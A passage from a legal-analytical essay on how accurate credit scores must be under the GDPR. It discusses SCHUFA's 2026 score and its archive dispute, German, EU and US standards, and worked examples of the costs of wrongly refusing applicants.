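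The noise also affects who gets a loan. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would remove up to half of the difference in approval rates between minority and other applicants. Nearly half of the additional loans to minority applicants would go to people lenders had wrongly refused, given their chances of repaying when they applied. These estimates are less certain than the AUC figures because, in the simplified model, lenders accept or refuse applicants but do not adjust interest rates.

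Noise can also perpetuate itself, because someone who can't get credit builds no credit history, and the next lender has just as little to go on. Anna's file is short because she chose to avoid credit, but the file of someone whom lenders have repeatedly refused may look much the same.

The study has two other limits. Blattner and Nelson inferred people's ethnicity from names and addresses and used the bureau's estimates of their incomes, although both matched what borrowers had reported on mortgage records fairly well. They also studied an American score, and a German score uses different data, so its gap could be larger or smaller.

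### Age, sex and address

Some European scores appear to rest on even less than a short credit history. In June 2026 the privacy group noyb announced a class action against CRIF, one of Austria's largest credit bureaus. According to noyb's *Secret scoring* (2026), CRIF holds the names, dates of birth and addresses of almost all Austrian adults, and for 90% of the people affected the score depends mainly on address, sex and age. The 90% figure comes from the organisation suing CRIF, and CRIF may present a different one in court.

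noyb says that these data allow no real conclusions about whether a person is creditworthy. That is probably too strong as a statistical claim. Default rates may well differ between age groups and between neighbourhoods, and if 90% of 30-year-old women in a district pay their bills, a score of 90% for each of them is calibrated. The real weakness is separating power. Two women of the same age in the same building get the same score even if one has always paid on time and the other never has.

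Anna can at least wait for her account to get older, but someone whose score depends on age, sex and address can improve it only by moving house.

The Austrian courts may stop this kind of scoring without testing its accuracy. In September noyb reported that Austria's Supreme Court had found it unlawful for CRIF to obtain data from address publishers, because data collected for one purpose may not simply be used for another. A bureau can lose data for this reason even if they predict default well.

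SCHUFA says it handles empty files differently. Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance publisher, reports SCHUFA's statement that age, sex, origin and name are not criteria in its new score. SCHUFA does not calculate a score if it has little or no data on someone, and if it has no record of the person at all, it tells the company so. This is more honest than giving a score based on almost no data, but it doesn't necessarily help the customer, because a company may refuse someone without a score just as it would refuse someone with a bad one.

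### Studying SCHUFA's older scores from outside

Until 2026 anyone studying SCHUFA's scores had to work backwards from the results, because the outline of the method was public but the weights were secret. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Schufa-Score* (2025) describes a logistic regression and says that SCHUFA developed the 2001 version from about 6.7 million anonymised records, following people's conduct for 15 months. SCHUFA later put a simulator online to explain its scores, but Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) judged that it explained them only superficially.

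In 2018 two German organisations, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, tried to learn more about SCHUFA's scores through a project called OpenSCHUFA. They asked people to donate the copies of their data that SCHUFA had sent them. With enough copies, outsiders can see which entries tend to go with which scores, and look for odd results such as a poor score in a file without any default.

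The claimant in Landshut had a base score of 20.22, and Pfitzer reports the same base score for the man whose case began in Chemnitz. A match to two decimal places would be surprising if SCHUFA calculated a separate figure for everyone, but less so if, as SCHUFA explains, it assigns each person to a statistical group of people whose data looked similar in the past.

But donated files cannot show how often the scores are right. The donors are volunteers, who may have joined because they were unhappy with their scores. More importantly, a copy describes a person's file on the day SCHUFA produces it, so it doesn't include what she repaid afterwards. Without repayment data, nobody can calculate an AUC or check calibration.

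According to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, SCHUFA's older scores used loan enquiries without knowing the reason for them. Someone who asked three banks for an offer because she was close to insolvency was treated the same as someone comparing interest rates. SCHUFA created a separate category for price comparisons, but banks hardly used it. Treating them alike seems unfair to people comparing rates, but only repayment records can show how inaccurate their scores were.

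### The SCHUFA score of March 2026

SCHUFA launched a new score on 17 March 2026, and by 20 April more than 900,000 new users had registered with SCHUFA or its subsidiary bonify, according to SCHUFA (2026). The score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points SCHUFA awards for each of twelve criteria. Consumers and companies now see the same number. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world.

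The criteria resemble those in Anna's formula. People who complained to the advice centres mentioned the age of their oldest credit card, house moves and enquiries by companies. Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update*, a blog post by a money transfer company, lists a maximum of 264 points for payment defaults and 69 for the age of the oldest bank contract. If these figures are right, having no defaults can add almost four times as many points as having an old account.

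A formula with only twelve criteria may still predict well. Blattner and Nelson's regression with 35 variables performed about as well as a commercial score. SCHUFA may have given up some predictive power, or almost none, to make its score easier to explain. Its questions and answers about the new score contain no AUC, Gini or other measure that would show how much.

They also explain that SCHUFA dropped percentages for clarity. Points are easier to add up than log-odds, but the change has made the score harder to check. Unlike the old percentages, a score of 695 doesn't give a predicted default rate. People can still test whether those with more points default less often, but nobody can test calibration until SCHUFA states what default rate it expects at 695.

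The new score also replaces separate versions for banks, mail-order companies, telephone companies and other industries, which SCHUFA had created because default rates differ between industries. With a single score, letters should no longer show a different percentage for every enquiry. But the default rate for people with 695 points may be quite different for phone contracts than for mortgages. Since the accuracy principle depends on purpose, a good result in one industry would not prove that the score is accurate enough in the other.

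Many of the complaints in vzbv's report are about scores that fell when SCHUFA changed systems. One man's rating rose under the old system and "crashed" the next day under the new one. Another man, who had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, was indignant about his score of 695. Neither case proves an error. Two sound formulas can give the same person different scores, and SCHUFA had told consumers that the old and new scores were not comparable. The wealthy man may well be a better risk than his score suggests, but SCHUFA records how people deal with their contracts, not how much money they have.

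A more serious complaint came from several people who lost points after switching to a cheaper bank account or credit card. SCHUFA deletes a trouble-free account or card from its files as soon as the company reports that the contract has ended. If a woman replaces her only credit card after 15 years, the oldest card in her file may be a few days old. Every entry is correct, but her file looks like that of someone who has just got their first card. The deletion rule protects her privacy but also removes evidence in her favour. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

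One consumer asked SCHUFA to review a score he disagreed with. SCHUFA answered that the score was correct and could not be changed. This presumably meant that SCHUFA had added up his points properly. He learned nothing about whether those points reflect the risk that he won't pay.

### The dispute over the "shadow database"

In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA keeps old records in a separate database after the normal storage periods end. According to Ernicke's *Schufa*, these include loans, accounts, payment defaults and seizures. SCHUFA says the records do not affect current scores. It uses them to calculate what score a person would have had at an earlier date under the new formula, and then checks whether that score would have predicted later payment problems.

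noyb considers this illegal. noyb's *‘Shadow database’ scandal*, published in August, accuses SCHUFA of keeping millions of records that it should have deleted, potentially affecting all 69 million people in its files. It also objects that SCHUFA uses the records for tests on behalf of its customers, and so makes money from them, and that it leaves them out when people ask for a copy of their data. noyb demanded that SCHUFA stop.

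SCHUFA refused, telling the news service MLex that it needs the data to develop scientifically robust scores and verify their quality (*Schufa defends controversial credit database despite Noyb allegations*, 2026). In a fuller reply reported in *Streit um „Schattendatenbank“* (Hesse, 2026), SCHUFA calls the database a separate archive that it also needs for legal records and data protection checks. It says it discloses older data to people who specifically ask for them, and promises a new approach to access requests in 2027. noyb has announced that it will seek an injunction.

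SCHUFA is right that it can't test a score without old records, and if the accuracy principle covers scores, SCHUFA has a duty to test them. But this does not settle how long it may keep the records or whether the records have to identify people.

SCHUFA's history weakens its case on that last point, since it developed the 2001 score from anonymised records. banking.vision's *The SCHUFA shadow database* (2026), an article on a banking consultancy's website, argues that anonymised data would not be enough for testing new scores on a particular bank's customers. That is plausible, because somebody has to match the bank's customers with SCHUFA's old files. That need justifies keeping a link between the two for as long as the test requires, but it is a weaker reason for keeping everybody's old debts in case a bank asks. The article describes the legality of the archive as unsettled.

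### What outsiders cannot test

SCHUFA's defence implies that it can run the test Anna needs. If it can calculate what score each person would have had in the past and compare that with their later payments, it can do the same separately for people with young accounts. It would then know whether the points they lose for that match their actual risk.

Nobody else described here has all the necessary data. Consumers lack other people's repayment records, banks lack repayment records for most of the people they refused, and researchers who collect donated files have many scores but no record of outcomes.

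SCHUFA has a commercial reason not to publish test results, because competitors could use them in advertising and claimants could use them in court. It could also cite the privacy of the people in its files, but Blattner and Nelson's study shows that this second problem can be solved. TransUnion matched the different datasets itself and gave the two researchers only records without names, which still let them measure how well the score worked for each group.

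The Hessian data protection commissioner could ask SCHUFA for a simple table of how many people at each score level later defaulted, with a separate column for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. The commissioner would not need SCHUFA's consent. SCHUFA says the authority has unrestricted access to all its data protection procedures.

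## Existing standards that already set a level of accuracy

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would use each sector's own standards to decide what "accurate enough" means. Lending has many, because lawmakers, bank supervisors and credit bureaus have all written rules about credit data or scoring models. Such a rule helps Anna only if a court can use it to decide whether a bureau may sell a score of 86% for people who repay at a rate of 92%.

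### A "scientifically recognised" procedure in Germany

Until November 2026, the obvious candidate for such a standard was section 31 of the German data protection act. It required the data behind a score to be "demonstrably essential" for calculating the probability, on the basis of a "scientifically recognized mathematic-statistical procedure" (translation from activeMind.legal, *Protection of commercial transactions in the case of scoring and credit reports*). It did not specify an error rate. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, describes how SCHUFA met the requirement through independent outside experts, disclosure to the supervisory authority and recognised methods such as logistic regression.

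When the Wiesbaden court referred OQ's case to the CJEU, it doubted that section 31 was compatible with EU law. An act of 12 May 2026 replaced section 31 with a new section 37a from 20 November (Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026)). The new section keeps the substance of the statistical requirement, according to the committee report on the bill (Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026)).

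This requirement is weaker than it sounds because it covers which data a bureau uses, not how much weight each item gets. Anna's bureau can easily show that the age of a person's oldest account helps to predict repayment, as it must, since even the correct deduction of 0.3 means that people with young accounts default somewhat more often than otherwise similar people. The bureau therefore meets the requirement even though it deducts 0.9 instead of 0.3.

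The test is even easier to pass with a large file. Suppose 5.0% of 100,000 people without some characteristic default, compared with 5.2% of 100,000 people who have it. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it barely helps a lender predict whether any one of them will default. ULD (2005), a study by Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, similarly criticised German lenders for using many characteristics that were statistically significant but of questionable value for judging creditworthiness. The study also surveyed 500 credit institutions, of which 29 replied.

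A court could interpret the word "procedure" more strictly. Statisticians who estimate a formula by logistic regression also compare its predictions with what happened later before they consider it sound. If that comparison is part of a recognised procedure, a bureau that has never checked its deduction for young accounts hasn't followed one. In its 2021 list of conditions for a lawful score, LfDI Baden-Württemberg said that, besides using relevant data, a bureau must have enough material for the forecast and must assess the person individually. The last two conditions are harder to meet when a file is as short as Anna's.

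Unlike section 31, section 37a requires a bureau to tell a person, on request, the predictive value of her specific score, as well as the data and criteria it used, the most influential weights and the recipients. The committee suggests the bureau could state a Gini coefficient, and says it should compare the score with those of other parts of the population. But a good Gini coefficient would not show that Anna's 86% is right. Since the duty refers to the *specific* score, the better answer would be the share of people with that score who later repaid. This would be particularly informative for SCHUFA's new score, which is no longer a percentage.

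A person can also contest a decision based on a score and demand that a human decide instead. The committee expects about 20,000 such objections a year and allows 15 minutes of work for each, which is enough to look up a file and write a letter but not to examine a formula.

The rules on unpaid debts are much more exact. A debt may lower a bureau's score only if it meets one of five conditions, for example that a court has confirmed it or the debtor has expressly acknowledged it. Another is that the debtor was reminded in writing at least twice, the first time at least four weeks ago, was warned that a bureau might take the debt into account, and has not objected. Parliament could be precise here because reminders are easy to count. These conditions keep disputed debts out of a score, but they don't help someone whose file is correct.

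The new section deliberately makes scores less accurate in one respect, by banning the use of age, sex, names, addresses, social network data, and payments into and out of bank accounts. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, objected to the absolute ban on address and account data. In the committee, the AfD party argued that scores would become less informative and that consumers would then consent to the use of the missing data in return for better terms. The party has a point about scores becoming less informative, since Anna's bank account shows her regular rent payments, and a rent record raised her score from 86% to 94% at the second bureau. The committee justified the ban on the grounds that payments reveal a great deal about how a person lives. A bureau can hardly breach the accuracy principle by leaving out payments, but it still has to get the repayment rate right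 for the data it may use.

Section 37a also has limited reach. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution of the German data protection authorities, treats the section purely as an exception to Article 22's ban on automated decisions. If a loan officer really decides and the score is only one factor, section 37a does not apply directly. A bureau that relies on its legitimate interests should still consider the reasons behind the section's lists of banned data and permitted debts. The authorities add that the GDPR leaves no room for a national law to set its own conditions for the lawful use of particular data.

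### Models that protect a bank's capital

EU law sets stricter requirements for the models that banks use to calculate their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. With its supervisor's permission, a bank may make its own estimates of how likely its borrowers are to default. Under Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, its model must have "good predictive power" and no "material biases". The bank generally needs at least five years of data from at least one source. Article 185 requires it to compare predicted and actual default rates regularly for each grade of borrower, and to find out why if they differ by more than expected.

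That is close to the check Anna needs, but the regulation sets no minimum AUC. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has them report each year whether a model's AUC has fallen since its first validation. A model that was mediocre at first validation can therefore pass this test as long as it doesn't get worse.

The ECB's statistical test of calibration is one-sided and checks only whether a bank has underestimated the risk of default. The 10,000 people with a score of 86% have a predicted risk of 14%. Of the 4,000 with young accounts, only 8% default, so the bank would easily pass if tested on this group. Of the 6,000 with older accounts, 18% default, so it would fail. The test therefore detects underestimates of risk, which could lose the bank money, but not the overestimate that leads the bank to refuse Anna a loan.

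Other capital rules also favour overestimates. A bank must add a "margin of conservatism" when its data or methods leave room for error, and it must assume a default risk of at least 0.05% for a consumer, however good her record. This is sensible for keeping a bank solvent, but if the bank also used the margin in lending decisions, people with short credit files would look riskier than its best estimate suggests, because it has less information about them. In its guidelines, the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, tells banks to calculate the best estimate and the margin separately. A court that wanted to borrow from the capital rules could therefore use the estimate and ignore the margin.

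These rules do not bind a credit bureau, which isn't a bank, but they may still affect it through its customers. The same authority's 2020 guidelines on lending expect a bank that uses automated models to decide on loans to understand those models and continuously monitor the quality of their results. A bank can hardly do that for a score it buys unless the bureau gives it some evidence.

### Loans only to people who are likely to repay

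The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive protects borrowers more directly. Member states had to pass their implementing laws by November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, a date the Austrian parliament confirms in its summary of the Austrian bill. In Germany the new rules took effect on the same day as section 37a.

Before lending, a creditor must now assess the customer using relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may lend only if she is likely to meet her obligations. The German financial services research institute iff (2026) points out that the law does not clearly define which information a lender must ask for. This depends on the loan's type, length, amount and risks, and the courts will have to decide it case by case.

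The directive does not define "likely" by a percentage either. If it meant more than 50%, Anna would qualify with either score. During the German debate, the Greens wanted the law to specify when a customer is likely to repay an overdraft, based on a twelve-month repayment period. The committee rejected their motion (Deutscher Bundestag), but its report recommends a similar guide for lenders, under which the customer should be able to clear the overdraft from her spare income in no more than twelve monthly instalments. For an overdraft of €2,400, she would need €200 a month to spare. A lender can check this with a payslip and a list of expenses, but it measures whether she can afford the debt, not how well her behaviour has been predicted.

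The directive is meant to stop people from taking on debts they cannot repay, so a lender breaks the rules by accepting the wrong applicant. The duty to assess an applicant applies before a lender grants credit, so a lender that turns Anna down because of a bad score, without looking at her income, does not breach it.

### "Appropriate" accuracy under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The provider chooses how to measure accuracy and must state the results in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for specific groups, which could include people with new accounts.

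A bureau that reported a 92% repayment rate for a group it scores at 86% would be admitting the error in writing. But the instructions go to the lender, and Article 15 of the GDPR gives Anna no right to see them. Credit-scoring providers also generally assess their own compliance before putting a system on the market, although authorities can check it afterwards.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment is already law, while the changes to the GDPR are still pending.

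Some bureaus may also argue that their formulas are not AI. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some uses of logistic regression. Blasek considers an app that merely adds up SCHUFA's points too simple to count as an AI system, but leaves open whether selecting the twelve criteria involved one. SCHUFA had said it was avoiding complex AI models because they are harder to explain. When Blasek spoke in 2025, no authority had decided the question. The accuracy principle applies to personal data whatever method produced them, so it does not depend on whether a formula counts as AI.

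### How long an old debt stays relevant

The German credit bureaus' code of conduct is one of the few credit standards that contain a number. It sets storage periods of three years or 18 months for settled debts. The bureaus' trade association drafted the code, and the Hessian data protection commissioner approved it.

The Federal Court of Justice accepted these periods in general and allows earlier deletion only if the debtor's interest in it is significantly above average, according to heise online. SCHUFA welcomed the ruling and argued that lenders would grant fewer loans and charge higher interest without such data.

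The code gives a workable rule for the duty to keep data up to date where "necessary". However, the three-year period balances a debtor's interest in a fresh start against a lender's interest in a warning. It does not mark when an old default stops predicting a new one, which may happen sooner for a forgotten phone bill than for a series of unpaid loans.

### Two American standards

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a credit bureau to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about a person. Because the duty is to follow reasonable procedures, a bureau that did so is not liable under this rule for an error that still occurred. The GDPR is stricter on this point. Even after the American rule had been in force for four decades, about a fifth of the participants in the FTC's study got an error corrected.

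American courts have nevertheless used the rule against an unsound method. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A jury found its procedures unreasonable. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the class action could claim damages for the false alerts, because only their reports had gone to businesses.

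The alert was an inference that applied a framework, the matching rule, to a known fact, the name. The rule was poor, and comparing dates of birth was an obvious improvement that would have cleared many people. Anna's complaint is of the same kind if the bureau's own records show what the deduction should be.

The second American standard fits scoring formulas better. Regulation B, which implements the US ban on discrimination in lending, defines what makes a credit scoring system "demonstrably and statistically sound":

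- The lender must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- The system must serve the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing losses from bad debts.
- Its developers must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary to keep its predictive ability.

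The last condition addresses the fault in Anna's formula, which fitted an earlier generation of borrowers and was never updated. Regulation B also requires a lender that buys a system from someone else to validate it against its own customers' repayments as soon as it has enough repayment data. This deals well with the problem of a bureau selling one score for many purposes, because each lender has to find out whether the score works for its own loans.

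But an American lender needs a sound system only if it wants to use an applicant's age as a factor in a score, and even then it may not count age against anyone who is 62 or older. A lender whose formula ignores age can use a less sound system without breaking this rule. Germany's section 37a instead excludes age, however well it predicts.

### Doctors and diagnostic tests

Medicine is Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's main example of a field with an existing standard. Under the classic English test, from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. German law similarly requires treatment to follow generally recognised professional standards. In applying either rule, a court hears medical experts and considers whether the doctor worked as a competent colleague would have. Neither rule specifies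 how often a diagnosis must be right.

A profession could use such a test to excuse its own bad habits. To guard against this, the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a court may reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. If the same rule applied to scoring, a bureau could not defend an outdated weight by showing that other bureaus use it too.

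German medical law also offers a solution to Anna's lack of evidence. If a doctor fails to do a clearly needed test, the court may under certain conditions presume that this failure caused the patient's injury. The rule exists because the patient would otherwise be disadvantaged by missing evidence that the doctor should have collected. A bureau that never compared its scores with repayments has similarly failed to collect evidence. A court could consider this when deciding how much proof it can reasonably expect from Anna.

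Medicine does set numerical accuracy requirements for standardised tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization required rapid antigen tests to detect at least 80% of infected people and correctly clear at least 97% of uninfected ones. This shows that a regulator can set a separate limit for each kind of error, so that a manufacturer cannot make up for false alarms by finding more infections. The lender with 10,000 applicants would miss both limits, since it refuses 60% of future defaulters and accepts 85% of good borrowers. That does not prove its score unlawful, because a rapid test detects a virus that is already there, while a lender tries to predict defaults that may depend on a job loss next year.

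### Tests for job applicants

Hiring tests resemble credit scores more closely, because they also predict how a person will behave. Psychologists measure a test's predictive validity by the correlation between applicants' results and their later performance at work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In its model for reviewing tests, the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations rates a correlation below 0.20 as inadequate and one of 0.50 or more as excellent.

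For the lender with 10,000 applicants, the correlation between refusals and defaults is about 0.26. The psychologists would call that adequate, although 82.6% of the people the lender refuses would have repaid. Correlations are low when the predicted event is rare, so a threshold designed for ratings of job performance cannot simply be applied to defaults. The threshold also does not test calibration, because adding six percentage points to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

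The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by several US federal agencies, stated that no single minimum correlation between test results and job performance suits every job. The agencies generally accepted a test as job-related if its correlation with performance was statistically significant at the 5% level. If a test led to a much lower hiring rate for one ethnic group or sex, usually less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the employer had to provide this evidence, whoever had designed the test.

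Psychologists also expect a test to be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when it measures the same thing again. COTAN, the Dutch committee that reviews psychological tests, considers a reliability below 0.80 insufficient for important decisions about individuals but accepts 0.70 for less important ones. The credit standards above contain no comparable figure. Such a figure would help the man whose probabilities at a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, because he could ask how much of that variation reflected a change in his file.

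### Standards written to protect somebody else

The main objection to borrowing any of these standards is that they may allow the errors that harm individuals. Banks and bureaus helped to shape several of them, and others protect people whose interests differ from Anna's.

| Standard | What it fixes | Whom it mainly protects | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 37a | A procedure | People with scores | Data protection authorities and courts |
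| Bank capital rules | A procedure with statistical tests | Depositors and the financial system | Bank supervisors |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An adjective, "likely" | Borrowers at risk of too much debt | Supervisors and courts |
| AI Act | An adjective, "appropriate" | People affected by AI | The provider first, then authorities |
| German code of conduct | A number of months | Debtors and lenders | Data protection authority and courts |
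| Fair Credit Reporting Act | "Reasonable procedures" | Consumers and lenders | Federal agencies and courts |
| Regulation B | A procedure | Lenders and older applicants | Federal agencies and courts |
| Medical negligence law | The profession's practice | Patients | Courts, with expert witnesses |
| Reviews of hiring tests | Numbers for validity and reliability | Employers and applicants | Professional reviewers |

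The ECB's one-sided test is the strongest evidence for the objection, because a bank can pass it while overestimating the risk of thousands of people. Regulation B explicitly measures a system by the lender's business interests. Even section 31, a provision of data protection law, was headed "Protection of commercial transactions".

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius offer a partial answer, because they want existing rules to "inform" the GDPR standard as a guideline, not replace it. A court can therefore use the banks' method and the same repayment records, but check for overestimates as well as underestimates. For the 4,000 people with young accounts, it would find 320 defaults, compared with the 560 predicted by the bureau's figure.

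A bank has its own reasons to avoid overestimating risk, since doing so loses it good customers and ties up capital unnecessarily, but this incentive is weakest for the applicants it refuses.

EU law provides a better safeguard because no national scoring law can set aside the principles in Article 5. A bureau that complies with section 37a therefore has evidence in its favour, but not a complete defence. The same must apply to a code the industry wrote for itself. The Federal Court of Justice treated the code's storage periods this way when it allowed for exceptions.

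Existing standards are largely unhelpful for credit scores, because the court has to choose the level of accuracy itself. The standards that regulate lending mostly prescribe procedures or describe accuracy with adjectives instead of numbers. The clearest numbers come from virus tests and personnel selection, where the predictions differ in kind from those in credit scoring. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius make the proposal look easier than it is by using the example of a diagnosis by smell, which any medical expert would reject without needing a threshold.

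The procedures still give a court a starting point. Regulation B requires periodic revalidation, and the capital rules require a comparison of predictions and outcomes for each grade of borrower. Banks already make this comparison to protect their own capital. A bureau that holds the necessary records would struggle to argue that making the same comparison to protect the people it scores is too much effort.

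## How context changes the accuracy required

A bureau can measure how often its scores are wrong by comparing them with repayments, but the comparison does not establish how many errors the law allows. Where no sector standard applies, Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius say the answer depends on context, and they agree with Jiahong Chen that choosing a degree of accuracy always requires ethical reflection. This gives a court little guidance, but the literature and case law support six factors that are more definite.

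### Six factors

- The purpose of the data comes first, because *Nowak* ties accuracy to it. Dimitrova, quoting Gloria González Fuster, derives an upper limit from purpose as well: data should be accurate enough for it, "but not more accurate than that".
- Harm matters, both how severe it is and whether anyone can undo it. In *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, Häuselmann and Custers call for high accuracy where an organisation has power over someone who needs a job, a loan, insurance or a university place.
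- The two kinds of error often hurt different people. Biasin gives the example of security screening, where a false alarm can lead to the arrest of an innocent person and a missed one lets a criminal go unnoticed. In lending, the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal, and the lender bears much of the loss from a default.
- Greater accuracy costs money and staff time. It can also cost privacy, if the controller needs more data to achieve it.
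- A person may review the result before anyone acts on it. The AEPD lets the accuracy required of an AI system's output depend partly on later steps that correct its known errors, and it recommends human supervision as one of them.
- A controller can present the result as an estimate. The Swiss police in *Khelili* recorded a guess as if it were a fact, which made the error more dangerous.

Human review and labels justify a lower level of accuracy only if they change what happens to the person. A loan officer who always follows the score doesn't correct any of its errors. But a lender with a mediocre score could make better decisions, without improving the formula, by asking everyone it is about to refuse for a payslip. The AEPD calls the perfect system an illusion and looks at how well the whole process handles the system's defects.

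### The cost of a wrong refusal

The lender with 10,000 applicants refuses 1,725 of them, of whom 300 would have defaulted and 1,425 would have repaid. Suppose its loans are now larger, so that a default costs it €5,000 and a lost customer costs it €500. The table compares the lender's own costs with the total when €1,000 of harm to each wrongly refused person is included. All these amounts are invented.

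| | Lender's costs only | Including harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by avoiding 300 defaults | €1,500,000 | €1,500,000 |
| Lost through 1,425 wrong refusals | €712,500 | €2,137,500 |
| Balance | +€787,500 | −€637,500 |
| Break-even default rate | 9.1% | 23.1% |

The break-even rate is the default rate at which refusing people saves as much as it costs. It equals *w* ÷ (*w* + *d*), where *d* is the cost of a default and *w* is the cost of a wrong refusal. The rate is 500 ÷ 5,500, or 9.1%, if only the lender's costs are counted, and 1,500 ÷ 6,500, or 23.1%, if the harm to applicants is counted too. The people the lender refuses have a default rate of 17.4%, so using the score saves the lender money but costs more than it saves when the harm to applicants is included.

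The result depends heavily on how much harm one assumes. The balance turns negative if a wrong refusal harms the applicant by more than about €553. But defaults also harm borrowers, who may face debt collectors. If each default did the borrower more than €2,125 of harm, the balance would be positive again, even with €1,000 of harm from each wrong refusal.

These costs can also be used to calculate the accuracy required. With €1,000 of harm per wrong refusal, a formula that caught the same 300 defaulters would break even if it wrongly refused 1,000 people instead of 1,425, or 10.5% of the good borrowers instead of 15%. Avoiding those 425 wrong refusals is worth €637,500 in total, but only €212,500 of that goes to the lender. If the better formula cost €400,000, the lender would have no commercial reason to buy it, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost. A legal duty of accuracy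 could lead the lender to buy it anyway.

A negative balance does not prove that the score is wrong. The 17.4% may be calibrated, and the lender may be refusing people whose risk is too low to justify it. The lender could keep the score and offer these applicants smaller loans, or ask them for more information. The score would then be accurate enough for these milder uses but not for outright refusal.

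These calculations illustrate a balance but are not a legal test. The GDPR does not assign a monetary value to a wrong refusal, and a person who is wrongly refused a loan gets nothing from the money the lender saves on 300 other people. The total would also be the same if nearly all of the 1,425 people had young accounts, so it does not show how the harm is distributed.

### Grading harm without a price

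*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), published by the European Commission's research directorate, advises researchers who seek EU funding on how to assess the risks of AI to fundamental rights. Under its method, described in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor grades the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability and severity of harm, the number of people exposed to it and the difficulty of remedying it. The method uses no numerical score and does not average the grades across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot cancel out a high risk to equal treatment.

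This suits the accuracy principle better than a sum in euros because it keeps a serious harm to a few people visible. Its examples of AI that can affect consumers' rights include credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing.

The method also addresses a weakness of the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses. According to Rijo, the note argues that organisations tend to describe every risk in data protection terms, which obscures the effect on other rights. For example, a bureau might list "inaccurate data" as a risk without mentioning that a family can lose a flat because of a wrong score.

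The grades indicate how much is at stake but not how many errors are acceptable. Two careful assessors may also disagree about whether a harm is medium or high. The note is advice for researchers and expressly not official EU guidance. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require banks and insurers that use AI for credit and pricing decisions to make a similar assessment. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a separate questionnaire for that assessment.

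### Four uses compared

The same factors lead to very different accuracy requirements for a phone contract, a mortgage, an advertising profile and a fraud flag. The grades in this table are illustrative.

| Use | Harm of an error | Can someone undo it? | Cost of a closer look | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone contract for €10 a month | Low to medium | Usually, with a prepaid card | High for such a small sum | Moderate |
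| Mortgage | High for both kinds of error | With difficulty | Small compared with the loan | High |
| Advertising profile | Usually low | Usually | High for a single advert | Low |
| Fraud flag that triggers a check | Medium | Yes, if the check is quick | Part of the process | Moderate |
| Fraud flag that stops a payment | Very high | Often too late | Small compared with the harm | Very high |

A phone contract like the one CK wanted would be worth €240 over two years. A phone company could hardly spend €100 on examining each customer's finances, so a fairly rough forecast is acceptable, especially if the company offers a prepaid card to anyone it turns down. The facts behind the forecast must still be correct, so if the bureau has recorded a namesake's debt against the customer, it must correct the entry however small the contract is.

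On a €300,000 mortgage, the same €100 is a trivial expense, so the lender can reasonably check income, expenses and any doubtful entry by hand. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, she may lose the house she wanted, and the next lender may repeat the mistake if it buys the same score. She may also be harmed by a wrong acceptance, because she could later lose the house and her savings. The lender should therefore look for both overestimates and underestimates of risk, separately for large groups such as people with recently opened accounts.

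Häuselmann and Custers observe that targeted advertising only has to be more accurate than untargeted advertising to attract companies. If 1% of the public responds to an advert and 1.5% of a target group does, targeting makes the campaign 50% more effective, even though 98.5% of the group ignore it. Showing someone the wrong shoes does little harm, but an advertising profile that labels a person as pregnant or in financial trouble can embarrass her in front of anyone who sees her screen. If a lender bought the profile to decide on loans, its purpose would change and it would have to be more accurate.

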